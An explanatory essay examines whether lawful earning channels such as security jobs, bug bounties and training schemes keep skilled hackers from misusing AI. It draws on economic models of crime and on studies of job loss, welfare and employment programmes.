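# Whether Legal Ways to Earn Keep Skilled People from Misusing AI

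## The claim and the markets it concerns

Artificial intelligence models can write software, search programs for security flaws and compose persuasive messages, all of which are as useful to criminals as to employers. AI companies and governments mostly respond by restricting what the models will do, monitoring how people use them and prosecuting offenders. Another proposal is to give skilled hackers and scientists lawful ways to earn a decent living, on the theory that fewer of them would then turn capable AI systems to crime or other harm. The argument predates these models. Security professionals have made it about hackers for more than a decade, and governments acted on a version of it when they paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research.

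A legal earning channel is any lawful way to earn money from a skill that could also do harm, such as a job, freelance work, a research grant or a reward for reporting a software flaw. Diversion happens when someone who would otherwise have done harm does lawful work because it became available or began to pay better.

The strong form of the claim is that legal income is the main thing keeping skilled people from using AI maliciously. The weak form is that better legal income reduces misuse somewhat, for some people. The two need different evidence, since a well-paid engineer who runs a criminal network at night counts against the strong form but not the weak one. The weak form is hard to disprove because a 1% fall in misuse would satisfy it as well as a 40% fall, though the size of the fall is most of what matters for policy.

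The misuse is mainly computer crime: intrusion, malware and fraud. Zino Haro's *The Rise of Youth Cybercrime*, a brief from the think tank New America, separates cyber-dependent crime, which cannot exist without computers (ransomware, for example), from cyber-enabled crime, older offences such as fraud and identity theft that have moved online. Haro says AI makes fraud faster and more personal without changing its nature, but lowers the skill needed for cyber-dependent attacks. The distinction matters because a security job is a plausible alternative for someone who writes ransomware but a much less obvious one for someone who sends scam emails. Using AI to help make weapons, such as biological or chemical ones, is rarer and graver. The skilled people in that case are scientists, whose lawful employers are laboratories and universities, and one failure could outweigh many successes.

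### Who makes the argument

*We need a cybersecurity curriculum taught by hackers*, a TechRadar opinion article by the chief security officer of the software company Ivanti, makes something close to the strong claim. The officer writes that dark-web forums now carry résumés from teenagers and from technology workers who have lost their jobs, while the world is short of an estimated 4.8 million security staff. The article proposes that experienced hackers teach teenagers and that somebody pay the teenagers as well, "so legitimate work competes with illegitimate offers". It argues that the difference between a defender and a criminal is often "which opportunity arrives first". But the officer concedes, citing Britain's National Crime Agency, that young hackers care first about reputation and status, and that money becomes important only once habits and allegiances have formed. If that is right,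 pay alone would start to matter too late for many of them, and most of the benefit would come from the mentoring and the early start.

Others make parts of the same case. A contributor to Computer Weekly complains that nobody guides curious young hackers towards anything constructive before organised crime notices them. Haro quotes Ian Glover, a former president of the security industry body CREST, who said that schemes for young offenders work best when they show that lawful work can pay at least as well as crime. Haro also admits that nobody has yet comprehensively measured what the private schemes achieve.

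Bounty companies have made a softer version of the claim to legislators. A bug bounty is a published offer to pay outsiders who find and report a security flaw. HackerOne, a San Francisco company, runs such offers for other organisations. Its chief executive, Marten Mickos, told a U.S. Senate hearing in February 2018 that the model "offers meaningful work to anyone with the inclination", and that hackers use the money to support families, pay for education and start careers (*Senate Hearing 115-656*). Deborah Chang, a vice-president of the company, said nearly the same to Canadian members of parliament a year later (House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security, *Evidence*, 2019).

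Both of them said that HackerOne keeps data on every hacker and rewards only conduct within the rules, so "criminals go elsewhere". Neither said that bounties reform criminals. Chang also reported that one in four hackers in the company's own community had at some time left a flaw unreported because the organisation had no way to receive a report. As far as the testimony shows, those hackers did nothing with what they had found, so for them a bounty adds a useful report without diverting anybody from crime. But the testimony is also poor evidence against diversion, because a company that wants the Pentagon as a customer has good reason to insist that its hackers were never criminals.

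The closest thing to a forecast is in *Markets for Cybercrime Tools and Stolen Data* (2014), by Lillian Ablon, Martin Libicki and Andrea Golay of the US research institute RAND. They interviewed more than two dozen academics, reporters, police and security vendors. They list among the agreed predictions that the best hackers would probably leave the black market, which exists for crime, for the "gray" market, where people trade flaws and attack code without necessarily breaking any law. Michael Callahan of Juniper Networks, the equipment maker that sponsored the study, described an "economic seesaw" in which selling legally at some point becomes the more attractive choice. His remark appeared in The Register's *Forget black hats*, under a headline saying that the best hackers were already "getting legit". Ablon and her colleagues were more careful, giving no data on anyone having moved and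 leaving it to future research whether bounties or better pay could draw talent off the illicit markets.

### Four conditions

Suppose a programmer writes malware for a criminal group, with an AI model's help, and a security firm in the same city starts hiring. For the firm's arrival to reduce harm, four things must hold:

1. Money matters to the person.
2. The channel reaches that person.
3. Legal work displaces the crime and is not merely added to it.
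4. Nobody takes the vacated place.

A programmer who attacks companies to gain status among friends, or out of a grudge, may not care what the firm pays. Mickos cited a HackerOne survey of more than 1,000 hackers in which profit was the fourth most common motive, behind learning, challenge and fun. But those hackers had already chosen lawful work, and criminals' motives may well differ. In RAND's chronology of the black market, financial gain overtook notoriety as the main motive in 2003 and 2004.

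Paperwork and entry requirements can keep skilled people out of legal work, and this barrier is probably underrated. HackerOne collects tax information before it pays anyone. Some of its customers require background checks, and some accept only citizens of certain countries. Haro says some US employers exclude applicants with criminal records, which shuts out the people it would be most valuable to steer into legal work. The Ivanti officer blames job advertisements that demand degrees and certificates. Employers can therefore be short of security staff while skilled people cannot get hired.

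Displacement can fail even when the person takes the job, since a salaried tester can still break into systems in the evening. John McKay, chair of Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security, raised a version of this problem with HackerOne's founder, Jobert Abma, when he asked what happens if a hacker finds a flaw that is worth more undisclosed. Abma replied that with so many people searching, someone else would probably find and report the same flaw. That is a good answer for a single flaw, but the hacker remains free to sell the next one. Abma also told the committee that bounties had created a "reverse incentive" for criminal hackers, because black-market prices rise as more people look for flaws honestly. If so, drawing some people into legal work also raises the reward for those who stay out of it.

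A legal channel for earning can even end up paying for a crime. In 2016 two intruders downloaded data on about 57 million users of the ride-hailing company Uber and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bounties, warned a U.S. Senate panel about the consequences of paying $100,000 for a breach and $10,000 for an honestly reported flaw.

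Replacement occurs when someone else takes up the criminal work a diverted person leaves. Ablon and her colleagues included it in their forecast, saying that once the best hackers leave, average ones remain and can rise to the top of the black market. They also found that after police close a forum or arrest a leading supplier, substitutes appear almost immediately. For a criminal buyer, losing a supplier to a legal job leaves much the same vacancy as losing one to arrest. Harm might still fall if the newcomer is less skilled, though an AI model that makes up for missing skill would reduce that benefit.

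A study can settle any one of these conditions and leave the other three open.

### Where computer skills earn money

Salaried security work is the largest and steadiest lawful market. According to Moussouris, nearly 780,000 people held security jobs in the US in 2017, and about 350,000 posts were open. The shortage persists. UNICRI (2026), the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, cites a finding that two in three organizations report a critical lack of security professionals, and suggests that young people could help fill the gap. Freelance platforms require less of newcomers. Clients post tasks, such as repairing a website or testing it for weaknesses, and programmers anywhere bid for them.

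In a bug bounty, a company publishes which systems outsiders may test and under what rules. When a hacker reports a flaw, the company checks the report, pays according to how serious the flaw is, and repairs it. Someone who reports a flaw the company already knew about may get nothing. In 2018, Mickos put the average payment at about $500 and the highest on offer at $250,000. Uber's security chief, John Flynn, told the same hearing that the company had paid about $1.3 million in all and that more than 500 researchers had taken part over nearly three years, an average of at most about $2,600 each. A hacker can work for many companies at once, but a single programme like Uber's only supplements a living for most participants.

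Exploit brokers buy working attacks on software and resell them, often to governments. The most valuable attacks use zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. RAND published 2012 prices, now out of date, that ranged from $5,000 for an attack on Adobe's document reader to $250,000 for one on Apple's iPhone software. Some of its sources thought that a researcher could earn 10 to 100 times what a bounty paid. Moussouris argued in 2018 that defenders cannot match attackers on price but can offer public credit and a career. Sellers on one online forum gave similar reasons for preferring security firms to criminals: a smaller risk of being cheated and the chance of a job.

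However, when a hacker moves from the black market to a broker, the income becomes legal, but someone else may still use the flaw to do harm. The buyer usually wants the flaw to stay unfixed so that the attack keeps working. According to the Open Technology Institute, a US policy group, some intermediaries resell to criminals as well as to states.

Cybercriminals divide up their work. In ransomware, the attacker encrypts a victim's files, or threatens to publish them, and demands payment. TechRadar's *Why are cybercriminals getting younger?* describes how the operators of such schemes supply the platform to affiliates, who attack the victims and give up a share of the ransom. An affiliate need not be highly skilled. RAND found a hierarchy around such services, made up of administrators, technical specialists, brokers, vendors and "mules", who turn stolen accounts into cash. People earn more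 if they rank higher or work closer to the cash, so a mule with little technical ability can do well. The Register, citing the RAND study, reported that about 30 per cent of sellers in the markets for stolen cards and passwords take the money and deliver nothing. Anyone comparing a criminal offer with a salary has to allow for the risk of being cheated as well as the risk of arrest.

### Why a fall in crime is hard to read

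If a country funded paid apprenticeships for young hackers and recorded computer crime dropped the next year, the drop could have several causes. The apprenticeships might have worked, police might have closed a large forum, software makers might have repaired a flaw that half the criminal trade depended on, or offenders might have moved somewhere less visible. The last possibility is a real worry because RAND's interviewees expected closures to push business towards encrypted and invitation-only channels. A researcher who counted posts on open forums would then record a decline in crime when offenders had only moved.

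Nobody has a reliable count of the offenders. None of RAND's experts would estimate how many people take part in the black market, and almost a quarter of them spoke only anonymously. Arrest counts depend on police effort and offenders' carelessness as well as the amount of crime. Victims' reports are also unreliable because most breaches, in the RAND team's judgement, never became public. If companies became more willing to report breaches, the recorded total would rise even if the real one stayed the same. Crime involving AI is harder still to count, since the victim of a scam email usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it.

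The RAND study's discussion of ZeuS, a family of malware that criminals used to steal banking details, shows how easily one can read a story about jobs into such figures. Researchers counted new variants each month, and the count rose through the financial crisis to a peak of 5,079 in May 2009, then fell. To explain the rise, Ablon and her colleagues suggest that programmers who had suddenly lost their jobs may have moved into the black market. They offer an unrelated cause for the decline, new encryption that the makers of ZeuS had adopted. Both explanations are possible. But one author can produce many variants, so the count doesn't measure how many programmers were involved. If better encryption meant that investigators caught fewer variants, or that the makers needed fewer, the count would have fallen even if no programmer had gone back to work.

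A convincing test would compare similar people who did and did not get the legal offer, and track their later behavior by some means other than arrests. It would also check who replaced them in the criminal groups they left. No known study does all of this for AI misuse. The existing evidence covers only single steps of the claim, and much of it comes from ordinary crime, where researchers can at least link a person's wages to a police record.

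## How a skilled person weighs legal against illegal work

The economic case for diversion goes back to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. Gary Becker, then at Columbia University, treated the decision to offend like any other decision about how to spend one's time. People offend if they expect more from the crime than from the best other use of the same hours and resources. Offenders need not want different things from everybody else; it is enough that their costs and benefits differ. Becker wrote the expected benefit of an offence as

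EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

EU is expected utility, where utility is economists' measure of how well off an outcome leaves a person. Y is the income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment converted into a sum of money, and U is the function that turns income into utility. Y includes both cash and what Becker called psychic income, such as excitement and prestige.

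Becker mainly wanted to work out how much a society should spend on police, courts and prisons, so legal pay has a small part in his theory. The number of offences a person commits, O, depends on p, f and a catch-all variable u, which includes legal income, nuisance arrests, the person's willingness to break the law and other factors. When he set out the model, Becker gave one sentence to the prediction that matters here, that higher legal income reduces the incentive to offend.

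Hui and Zhou (2020), in *The Economics of Hacking*, a review of economic research on the subject, adapt the model to computer crime and write the legal alternative into the condition itself. A hacker offends if and only if

(1 − p) · Uc1 + p · Uc2 > Unc

- p is the probability of arrest and conviction.
- Uc1 is the utility of committing the crime and getting away with it, after the costs of carrying it out.
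- Uc2 is the utility of committing the crime and then suffering the punishment.
- Unc is the utility of not committing the crime.

Unc is the opportunity cost of crime, meaning the legal income and other benefits that a person gives up or risks by offending. A legal way to earn money works by raising this opportunity cost.

### A worked example

Suppose a programmer can earn $18,000 a year legally or $40,000 from crime. The chance of arrest and conviction is 5% each year, and a conviction would cost the equivalent of $200,000 in fines, lost earnings and lost freedom, so the expected penalty is $10,000 a year. The programmer also dislikes criminal work and would give up $8,000 a year to avoid it. Crime is then worth 40,000 − 10,000 − 8,000 = $22,000 a year, which is more than the legal job pays. If legal pay rises to $24,000, the programmer takes the legal job.

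Now suppose the programmer becomes more skilled, which raises both incomes by half. Legal pay goes from $24,000 to $36,000 and criminal income from $40,000 to $60,000. Crime now nets $42,000, so the programmer offends again. In the last two rows of the table, skill also raises the costs of crime.

| Case | Criminal income | Expected penalty | Distaste | Crime, net | Legal pay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
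| Starting point | $40,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $22,000 | $18,000 | Crime |
| Better legal pay | $40,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | Legal job |
| Skill raises both incomes by half | $60,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $42,000 | $36,000 | Crime |
| Skill raises the penalty by half too | $60,000 | $15,000 | $8,000 | $37,000 | $36,000 | Crime |
| Skill raises the distaste by half too | $60,000 | $15,000 | $12,000 | $33,000 | $36,000 | Legal job |

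The programmer in the first two rows breaks even at legal pay of $22,000, so a raise from $21,000 to $23,000 would make legal work the better choice, but a larger raise from $18,000 to $21,000 would not. The effect of a pay programme on a whole population therefore depends on how many people are close to their own break-even point, which can't be worked out from the average wage. Stronger enforcement can have the same effect as higher pay. Each extra percentage point on the chance of conviction lowers the value of crime by $2,000, so a rise from 5% to a little over 7% would make legal work the better choice for this programmer even at $18,000.

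The example treats income from all legal jobs as equal, but the type of job probably matters. Hui and Zhou argue that people who are good at computer crime tend to be educated and capable, so professional and technology jobs should draw more of them away from crime than the marginal jobs that might tempt a burglar. They concede that few studies have tested this. Those studies identified where an attack came from but not who was behind it, and hackers often work through computers in other countries.

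### When skill pays on both sides

In the third row, both gross incomes rise by 50%, but the net value of crime nearly doubles because the penalty and the distaste subtracted from the income from crime stay fixed. If everything grows in proportion, as in the last row, the person's choice doesn't change.

Isaac Ehrlich, an economist who had extended Becker's model, argued in *On the Relation between Education and Crime* (1975) that education need not deter anyone from crime if it raises legal wages, criminal wages and the losses from punishment by the same proportion. Education that raises only the legal wage, and with it the earnings a prisoner forgoes, should reduce crime. Most hacking skills look closer to the first kind, since the ability to find a flaw in a bank's website is worth money to both the bank and a thief. A professional certificate, a reference or a good record on a bounty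 platform is closer to the second, because it adds little to a criminal's earnings. This is a reason to think that a training scheme for young hackers would divert more of them from crime if it ended in a credential that employers accept than if it only taught them to hack.

Lochner (2004), in *Education, Work, and Crime*, gives the point a precise form. In Lance Lochner's model, people divide their time in each period between legal work, crime and learning, with the aim of maximising their expected income over a lifetime. Skill accumulates with learning, and prison stops both earning and learning. After some simplification, more skill makes a person less likely to offend when

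w + πβγ > χ

Here w is what a unit of skill adds to the legal wage, and χ (chi) is what it adds to the return from crime. The middle term is the extra loss that a skilled person expects from prison. In that term, π is how fast the chance of imprisonment rises with time spent on crime, γ (gamma) is the additional future income a person loses by being imprisoned for each unit of skill, and β (beta) discounts the future. If χ is larger than the left-hand side, more skill makes people more likely to offend.

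Lochner sets χ at zero for theft, robbery and other street crime, assuming that the skills employers pay for don't increase the gains from these crimes. Under that assumption, skill always discourages them. Those skills do increase the gains from white-collar offences such as forgery, fraud and embezzlement, so the theory predicts that these offences have a weaker negative relation with education, or even a positive one.

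The arrest figures fit this contrast, though loosely. Lochner compared American men of different ages and states, using arrest and census data from 1980 or earlier. One more year of average schooling was associated with a fall of slightly more than 10% in arrests for violent crime, and about the same for property crime. Arrests for white-collar crime rose by 11%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. The plausible range therefore runs from a small fall to a rise of about 25%, so the data do not establish that education increases white-collar crime. They do suggest that white-collar crime lacks the protective effect seen for street crime. Even this depends on arrests, which educated offenders may be better at avoiding. None of the three offence categories included hacking, so the figures are not direct evidence about it.

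Malware writing seems much more like forgery than like shoplifting, so χ is probably well above zero. It might even be unusually large. Hui and Zhou point out that a virus or phishing campaign can reach 10,000 devices for little more than the cost of reaching one, so a better attack brings in more money across all the victims, whereas a better salaried tester gets a raise. This advantage doesn't extend to all computer crime, since an intrusion tailored to one company costs more and leaves more traces with each additional target. Some legal work also scales, if the programmer owns a share of a successful product.

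So the theory gives no general prediction for skilled people. In a country where a good programmer earns five times as much as an average one, w is high and skill should make crime less likely. But the same skill may make crime more likely where a flat public-sector pay scale or a lack of employers keeps legal wages low.

### Doing both kinds of work

The programmer in the example picks either the job or the crime. *Participation in Illegitimate Activities* (Ehrlich, 1973) instead lets people divide their hours between the two. Many offenders, especially those who dislike risk, have a reason to do both because the legal wage insures them against the hazards of full-time crime, a result Ehrlich restates in a 1975 chapter. They spend more hours on crime when the gap between the criminal and the legal wage widens or the risk of unemployment in legal work rises, and fewer when punishment becomes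 more likely or more severe.

This is the theoretical reason to worry that people may take a legal job and continue committing crimes. Lochner cites survey figures showing that, among American males aged 16 to 23 in 1980, more than 90% of those engaged in crime had also earned over $100 from work during the year. That is little to earn in a year, but 69% of state prisoners in 1986 had also been employed when arrested. Most of these people were not computer criminals, who can probably combine crime with a job even more easily.

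In the time-allocation model, the decision depends on what the person could earn in the next hour. A full-time security job may raise a programmer's income a great deal without changing what they can legally earn in a free evening, because the employer doesn't pay for extra hours. Freelance work and bug bounties pay for extra hours at any time of day, so they compete with crime more directly for that time, although the pay is less certain. People with salaried jobs, however, have more to lose from a conviction.

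Ehrlich also includes the risk that legal work is unavailable. If the $24,000 legal job that was enough to divert the programmer came with a 10% chance of no work, and so no pay, that year, its expected income would drop to $21,600. That is just below the $22,000 from crime, so the programmer would offend. A steady but modest wage may therefore divert more people than a freelance market with higher advertised rates.

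Ehrlich shows that the more crime people commit, the more reason they have to spend time and money on avoiding detection. Professional criminals should therefore be underrepresented in arrest records, and a study that relies on arrests will tend to miss the most skilled offenders. He also explains reoffending without assuming weak self-control. A person who faces the same options after prison as before will tend to choose the same mix of legal and illegal work, and a criminal record usually makes the legal options worse.

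Pay can understate what young people stand to lose, because trainees also gain skills that raise their later wages. Lochner cites an estimate that young workers may spend as much as 50 to 60% of their time on the job acquiring skills. An apprentice on $18,000 who expects $70,000 in five years has much more to lose than a clerk on the same wage with no prospects. For the same reason, Lochner is wary of short wage subsidies for teenagers. A subsidy reduces crime while it lasts, but it may tempt teenagers to leave school for the subsidised job. They would then have fewer skills and more incentive to commit unskilled crime when the money stops. Training subsidies take longer to reduce crime but should have larger effects in the end. Those larger effects are less certain for hacking, because the training may also raise the returns to crime.

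### Risk, beliefs and motives

The arithmetic so far is for a risk-neutral person, who counts a 5% chance of losing $200,000 the same as a certain loss of $10,000. Most people dislike a gamble of that size. Suppose the programmer has $300,000 in savings and future earnings, and that each doubling of this wealth adds the same amount of utility, a standard way to represent moderate risk aversion. The criminal option is then worth about as much as a certain $17,000, and the programmer accepts the $18,000 job without a raise. If the programmer instead likes risk, legal work would have to pay more than $22,000 to compete.

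Becker inferred that offenders on balance prefer risk. A 10% chance of a $100,000 penalty has the same expected cost as a 5% chance of a $200,000 one, but people who dislike risk fear the larger penalty more, while people who enjoy risk fear the likelier one more. Becker drew his inference from early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, including some by Ehrlich, in which the probability of conviction usually mattered more than the sentence. If he was right, the least committed offenders earn less from crime than they could from safer legal work, and a job that merely matches criminal income will not attract them. But the inference holds only if offenders maximise expected utility. People who give little thought to a prison term several years away would also respond more to the chance of arrest than to the length of the sentence, whatever they felt about risk.

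Becker said explicitly that his approach doesn't require perfect knowledge, and Ehrlich's version uses the offender's own estimate of the risk, so both allow for the common objection that nobody knows the true odds. But the prediction then depends on beliefs that are hard to observe. If the programmer believes the chance of conviction is 1%, crime seems worth $30,000 and the $24,000 job is no longer enough. At 10%, crime seems worth $12,000 and the original $18,000 is plenty. Low estimates may be close to the truth for computer crime. Hui and Zhou cite an FBI official's estimate, published in 2014, that victims reported only about 10% of security incidents. Even after a report, investigators have to link an anonymous attack to a person who may live in another country. Where the risk of conviction is close to zero, deterrence depends almost entirely on legal pay.

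Using money to represent motives causes a deeper problem. If a hacker enjoys breaking into systems, the theory can count that enjoyment as part of the return from crime. If the thrill is worth $10,000 a year, legal pay has to exceed $32,000, unless the legal job is also exciting. But if the analyst can add any motive at any value, no behaviour could contradict the theory. Ehrlich accepts that crime always "pays" in this sense once all the psychic returns are counted. The theory's useful prediction is that raising the legal wage should reduce crime, other things being equal. The size of the reduction depends on how much money matters to hackers relative to everything else, and finding that out requires studying hackers themselves.

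### Why harsher penalties can backfire

All the calculations above treat the chance of conviction as given, but hackers and their victims can both influence it. *Cybercrime and Punishment* (Hong and Neilson, 2020) extends Becker's model to include a victim who invests in security. That investment may stop the attack and, if it does, also produces the evidence for a prosecution. In the model, a successful attack leaves too little evidence to convict anyone. *Economic Models of Crime, Misconduct, and Deterrence* (Hong, 2018) states more directly the underlying assumption that only the victim can detect and stop the offender, and only before the crime is complete.

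Under that assumption, the hacker risks punishment only by failing, so a harsher penalty makes failure more expensive. Suppose success brings $40,000 and failure costs $200,000. Each extra percentage point on the chance of success is then worth 1% of the $240,000 difference, or $2,400. If the penalty doubles, that point is worth $4,400. A week of preparation that costs the hacker $3,000 in time and adds one point therefore becomes worthwhile only after the penalty doubles. Hackers who stay in the business try harder, and their attacks succeed more often. Hong and Neilson find that above some threshold, a higher penalty also leads victims to spend less on security. They conclude that punishment may be unable to deter cybercriminals. Fining companies that fail to protect their networks can deter them, but may not be worth the cost.

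The result is probably too strong as a description of actual policing. Investigators sometimes trace a successful attack through a payment or an informant, and then punishment regains some of its usual effect. Hui and Zhou also report that countries which joined the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty on cooperation between police forces, had at least 11.8% fewer attacks that overload a system with traffic. Countries that joined but opted out of the cooperation had no such fall. Still, the model gives a reason to prefer higher legal pay to longer sentences, because higher pay makes abstaining more valuable without directly rewarding a more careful attack. The advantage is only partial, because someone with a good legal income loses more by going to prison and so also has a stronger reason not to fail if they offend anyway.

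### What happens to the crime that remains

A better legal offer also changes the crime market for those who refuse it. Hui and Zhou describe that market with a supply curve, which shows how much crime hackers will commit at each level of return, and a "demand" curve, which shows how much crime potential victims tolerate because preventing it would cost too much. When legal work becomes more attractive, supply falls, so there is less crime but the average return on it rises.

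Their explanation is that hackers with poor criminal prospects leave first, and those who stay were already making the most. That alone would not raise anyone's criminal income or give newcomers an additional reason to enter. But in their model, victims also cut back on security when losses fall, which makes each remaining attack more profitable. This gives replacements an incentive to enter, similar to the rise in black-market prices that HackerOne's founder described to Canadian legislators. In either case, the drop in the number of attacks overstates the benefit. If the number of attacks fell by 10% while the average loss from each rose by 5%, total losses would fall by only about 5.5%.

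## What happens to crime when people gain or lose legal income

Brazilian courts prosecute about 0.4% of men in steady formal jobs each year, whatever their age. Among 18- to 20-year-olds who lose a job, the figure reaches 1%. Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2022) report this gap in *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil*. It fits the economic theory well, but they don't assume that job loss caused it. Employers may dismiss workers who were already becoming involved in crime, and a man who has started selling drugs may stop turning up for work. To measure how income affects crime, researchers need a change in income that the person's own conduct did not cause.

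Earlier economists compared changes in crime across regions. When a national slump hits one industry, towns that depend on it lose more jobs than others, and researchers can compare what happens to crime in each. According to Britto and colleagues, who cite a 2015 survey of the field by Draca and Machin, these studies generally find that local crime rises with unemployment. But a town's crime rate doesn't show who offended or whether they needed the money. Newer studies follow individual people, either through government records or in experiments.

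### Losing income

Britto and colleagues linked employment records for Brazil's formal workforce to criminal cases filed between 2009 and 2017. They could match people only by full name, so they kept only adults with unique names, about half of the total. They studied mass layoffs, in which a firm with at least 15 workers dismissed a third or more of them within a year. Layoffs on that scale usually result from trouble at the firm rather than any one worker's conduct. The researchers paired each man who lost his job with a man who kept his that year and had the same age, pay band, time in the job, industry and state. They followed both for up to four years.

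Job loss raised a man's annual chance of prosecution by 23%, from 0.52% to about 0.64%, and the gap had not closed after four years. Prosecutions for economic crimes, such as theft, robbery and drug dealing, rose by 43%, and those for violent crimes by 17%. Formal earnings fell by 40%. Dividing the percentage change in prosecutions by the percentage change in earnings gives an elasticity of −0.58 for all crime and −1.08 for economic crime, so a 1% loss of earnings was associated with roughly a 1% rise in economic crime. The researchers do not treat these elasticities as causal, because a layoff also brings stress and free time.

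The 23% increase also starts from a very low base, so it amounts to 1.2 extra prosecutions a year for every 1,000 men who lost their jobs. Employers would have had to keep more than 800 of these men in work to prevent one prosecution a year. This would have prevented more crimes than prosecutions, since many offences never reach a court.

In *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?*, Deshpande and Mueller-Smith studied a group at much higher risk. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a US programme that makes monthly payments to poor people with disabilities, including children. Under a law of August 22, 1996, children receiving SSI who turned 18 after that date had to qualify again under stricter adult rules, while nearly all of those who had turned 18 earlier stayed on without a review. Two people born a few weeks apart could therefore have very different chances of keeping the payments. The researchers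 compared people whose 18th birthdays fell within ten months of the cutoff. The younger ones were 36 percentage points more likely to lose the benefit, which was worth nearly $10,000 a year.

Over the next two decades, losing the benefit raised the average number of criminal charges per person from 2.04 to 2.50, an estimate just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The evidence is much firmer for what the researchers classed as offences that bring in money, which were theft, burglary, robbery, fraud, drug dealing and prostitution. Those charges rose by 60%, from 0.63 to 1.0 per person. Other charges rose from 1.6 to 1.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The likelihood of spending time in prison in a given year rose from 4.7% to 7.6%.

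The effect on crime also grew as the difference in benefits shrank. In the first five years, losing the benefit at 18 made people 45 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to be without it, and 3.6 points more likely to be charged with a money-making offence. By 2007–2012, many in the comparison group had left the programme too, so the gap in benefits had shrunk to 14 points, but the gap in charges had grown to 5.7. The recession in those years probably explains part of this, because some people who had coped by working were first charged then. But Deshpande and Mueller-Smith found almost nobody who moved the other way, from crime in the early years to steady work later. If young hackers are anything like this, a legal offer will help much more before the first offence than after it, and studies of people losing income will overstate how much the same money helps people who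 have already offended.

### Theft, violence and the need for cash

Becker's model suggests that economic crime should respond most to legal pay, because wages and theft are both ways of getting money. Both studies of lost income fit this prediction, but the Brazilian study also found increases in crimes that don't bring in money. Prosecutions for disobeying an official order rose by 44% after mass layoffs, and prosecutions for damaging property rose by 24% in a wider sample of layoffs. Britto and colleagues suspect that psychological stress caused these increases. If they are right, some of the protection against crime comes from having a job at all, and a channel that provided the same income without the other parts of a job might prevent less crime.

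The best-designed test of giving people work found an effect only on violent crime. Heller (2014), in *Summer jobs reduce violence among disadvantaged youth*, ran a randomised trial with 1,634 students from 13 Chicago schools in violent neighbourhoods. The trial used a lottery to offer 730 of them an eight-week part-time job at the minimum wage of $8.25 an hour, with an adult mentor for about every ten participants. Over 16 months, students offered a job had 43% fewer arrests for violent crime than the control group (5.1 per 100 students, compared with 9.1). They had slightly more arrests for property crime (5.1 compared with 3.9), but that difference could easily be due to chance, and drug arrests hardly differed.

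Most of the fall in violence came after the jobs had ended, when the students had free time again and were no longer earning. Half of the students offered jobs spent ten of their 25 paid hours a week on lessons in managing emotions and conflict, and their arrests for violence fell by as much as those of the students offered only work. Heller thinks the most likely explanation is better self-control and decision-making, which the students could have learned from the work or the mentors. A summer's wages, about $1,400 on average, had no measurable effect on crimes that bring in money, but the trial could have missed a small fall in theft because property crimes lead to arrest far less often than violent ones. Earlier American job programmes for young people had mostly failed to reduce offending of any kind, and two that did reduce it in experiments cost more than their benefits were worth.

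Britto and colleagues used Brazil's unemployment insurance rules to study how income affects crime after a layoff. A worker who had claimed benefits after one layoff could claim again only if the next layoff came at least 16 months later. The researchers compared about 271,000 workers who lost a job within 60 days either side of that limit. Those who just qualified for benefits were 21% less likely to be prosecuted in the next six months than those who just missed out. This estimate is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. Among workers under 30, the reduction was 30% and the evidence was stronger.

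The benefit most likely reduced crime by easing a shortage of cash. It did not work by keeping people busy, since the workers who qualified spent 39% fewer months in work during that half-year. Nor did it give them more to lose by committing crime, because payments stopped when a worker found a formal job and continued after an arrest. A shortage of cash would also explain why prosecutions rose by 18% among sons who lived with a parent who had lost a job, although the sons' own work and pay had not changed.

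Stealing out of need is different from a programmer's choice between a legal and a criminal income. A person who steals to pay the rent stops once the rent is paid. A ransomware affiliate with a year's savings has no such need, so legal income would have to change his behavior by making legal work more attractive than crime. The insurance results do not test that effect.

Giving cash to people who need it does not always reduce crime. Britto and colleagues contrast their result with a Danish study by Bennett and Ouazad, which found that unconditional unemployment benefits had no effect on crime. Randomised studies from the 1970s, which Deshpande and Mueller-Smith cite, found that payments to former offenders increased reoffending, probably because the payments discouraged work.

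### One-off and continuing payments

When the Brazilian benefits ran out after five months, the number of recipients whom police caught committing a crime rose by 36% compared with similar men in work. Over three years, workers who had qualified for benefits were only about 3% less likely to be prosecuted than those who had not, which is not a detectable difference. The benefits seem to have lowered crime for a few months.

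A single payment can have the same effect over an even shorter period. According to Britto and colleagues, Munyo and Rossi estimated that raising the payment prisoners receive on release from 30 to 100 pesos eliminated reoffending on the first day. That is a large effect for an extra 70 pesos, but the estimate covers only that day.

Of the four main studies, only the Liberian experiment began with people who were already making a living illegally, so it comes closest to the kind of diversion proposed for hackers. In *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, Blattman and Annan (2016) studied former fighters who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. The programme offered agricultural training, counselling and capital in the form of inputs to start farming. Fourteen months after it ended, the men who had accepted the offer did more farm work, earned higher profits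 from it and spent fewer of their working hours on illicit activities. They were also less interested in fighting as mercenaries in a nearby war.

Training without capital appears to have achieved little. But men who never received their capital and expected a later cash payment instead cut back on illicit and mercenary activity more than anyone else. Blattman and Annan conclude that men respond to small changes in what peaceful work pays, and especially to ongoing or future incentives.

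One plausible reason is that a man still waiting for cash could lose it by leaving the country, while a man who already has his seed and tools can keep them and still go back to the mine. The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence than the experiment as a whole, unless chance alone decided who went without capital. It also concerns men who were still waiting, and this reason to stay out of trouble ends once the cash arrives.

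For hackers, this counts against free courses that lead to no paid work, since they resemble the training without capital. A single large reward for reporting a flaw is more like the capital. It could help someone set up in lawful work, but they would already have the money when the next criminal offer came and would not lose it by accepting. Payments in instalments, or a retainer that lasts as long as the person keeps to the rules, would come closest to the incentive that worked best in Liberia. The payments would need to last until the person had a legal career, or crime might rise when they stopped, as it did in Brazil in the sixth month. Hackers would also need to trust the payer, because a payment they don't expect to receive gives them no incentive.

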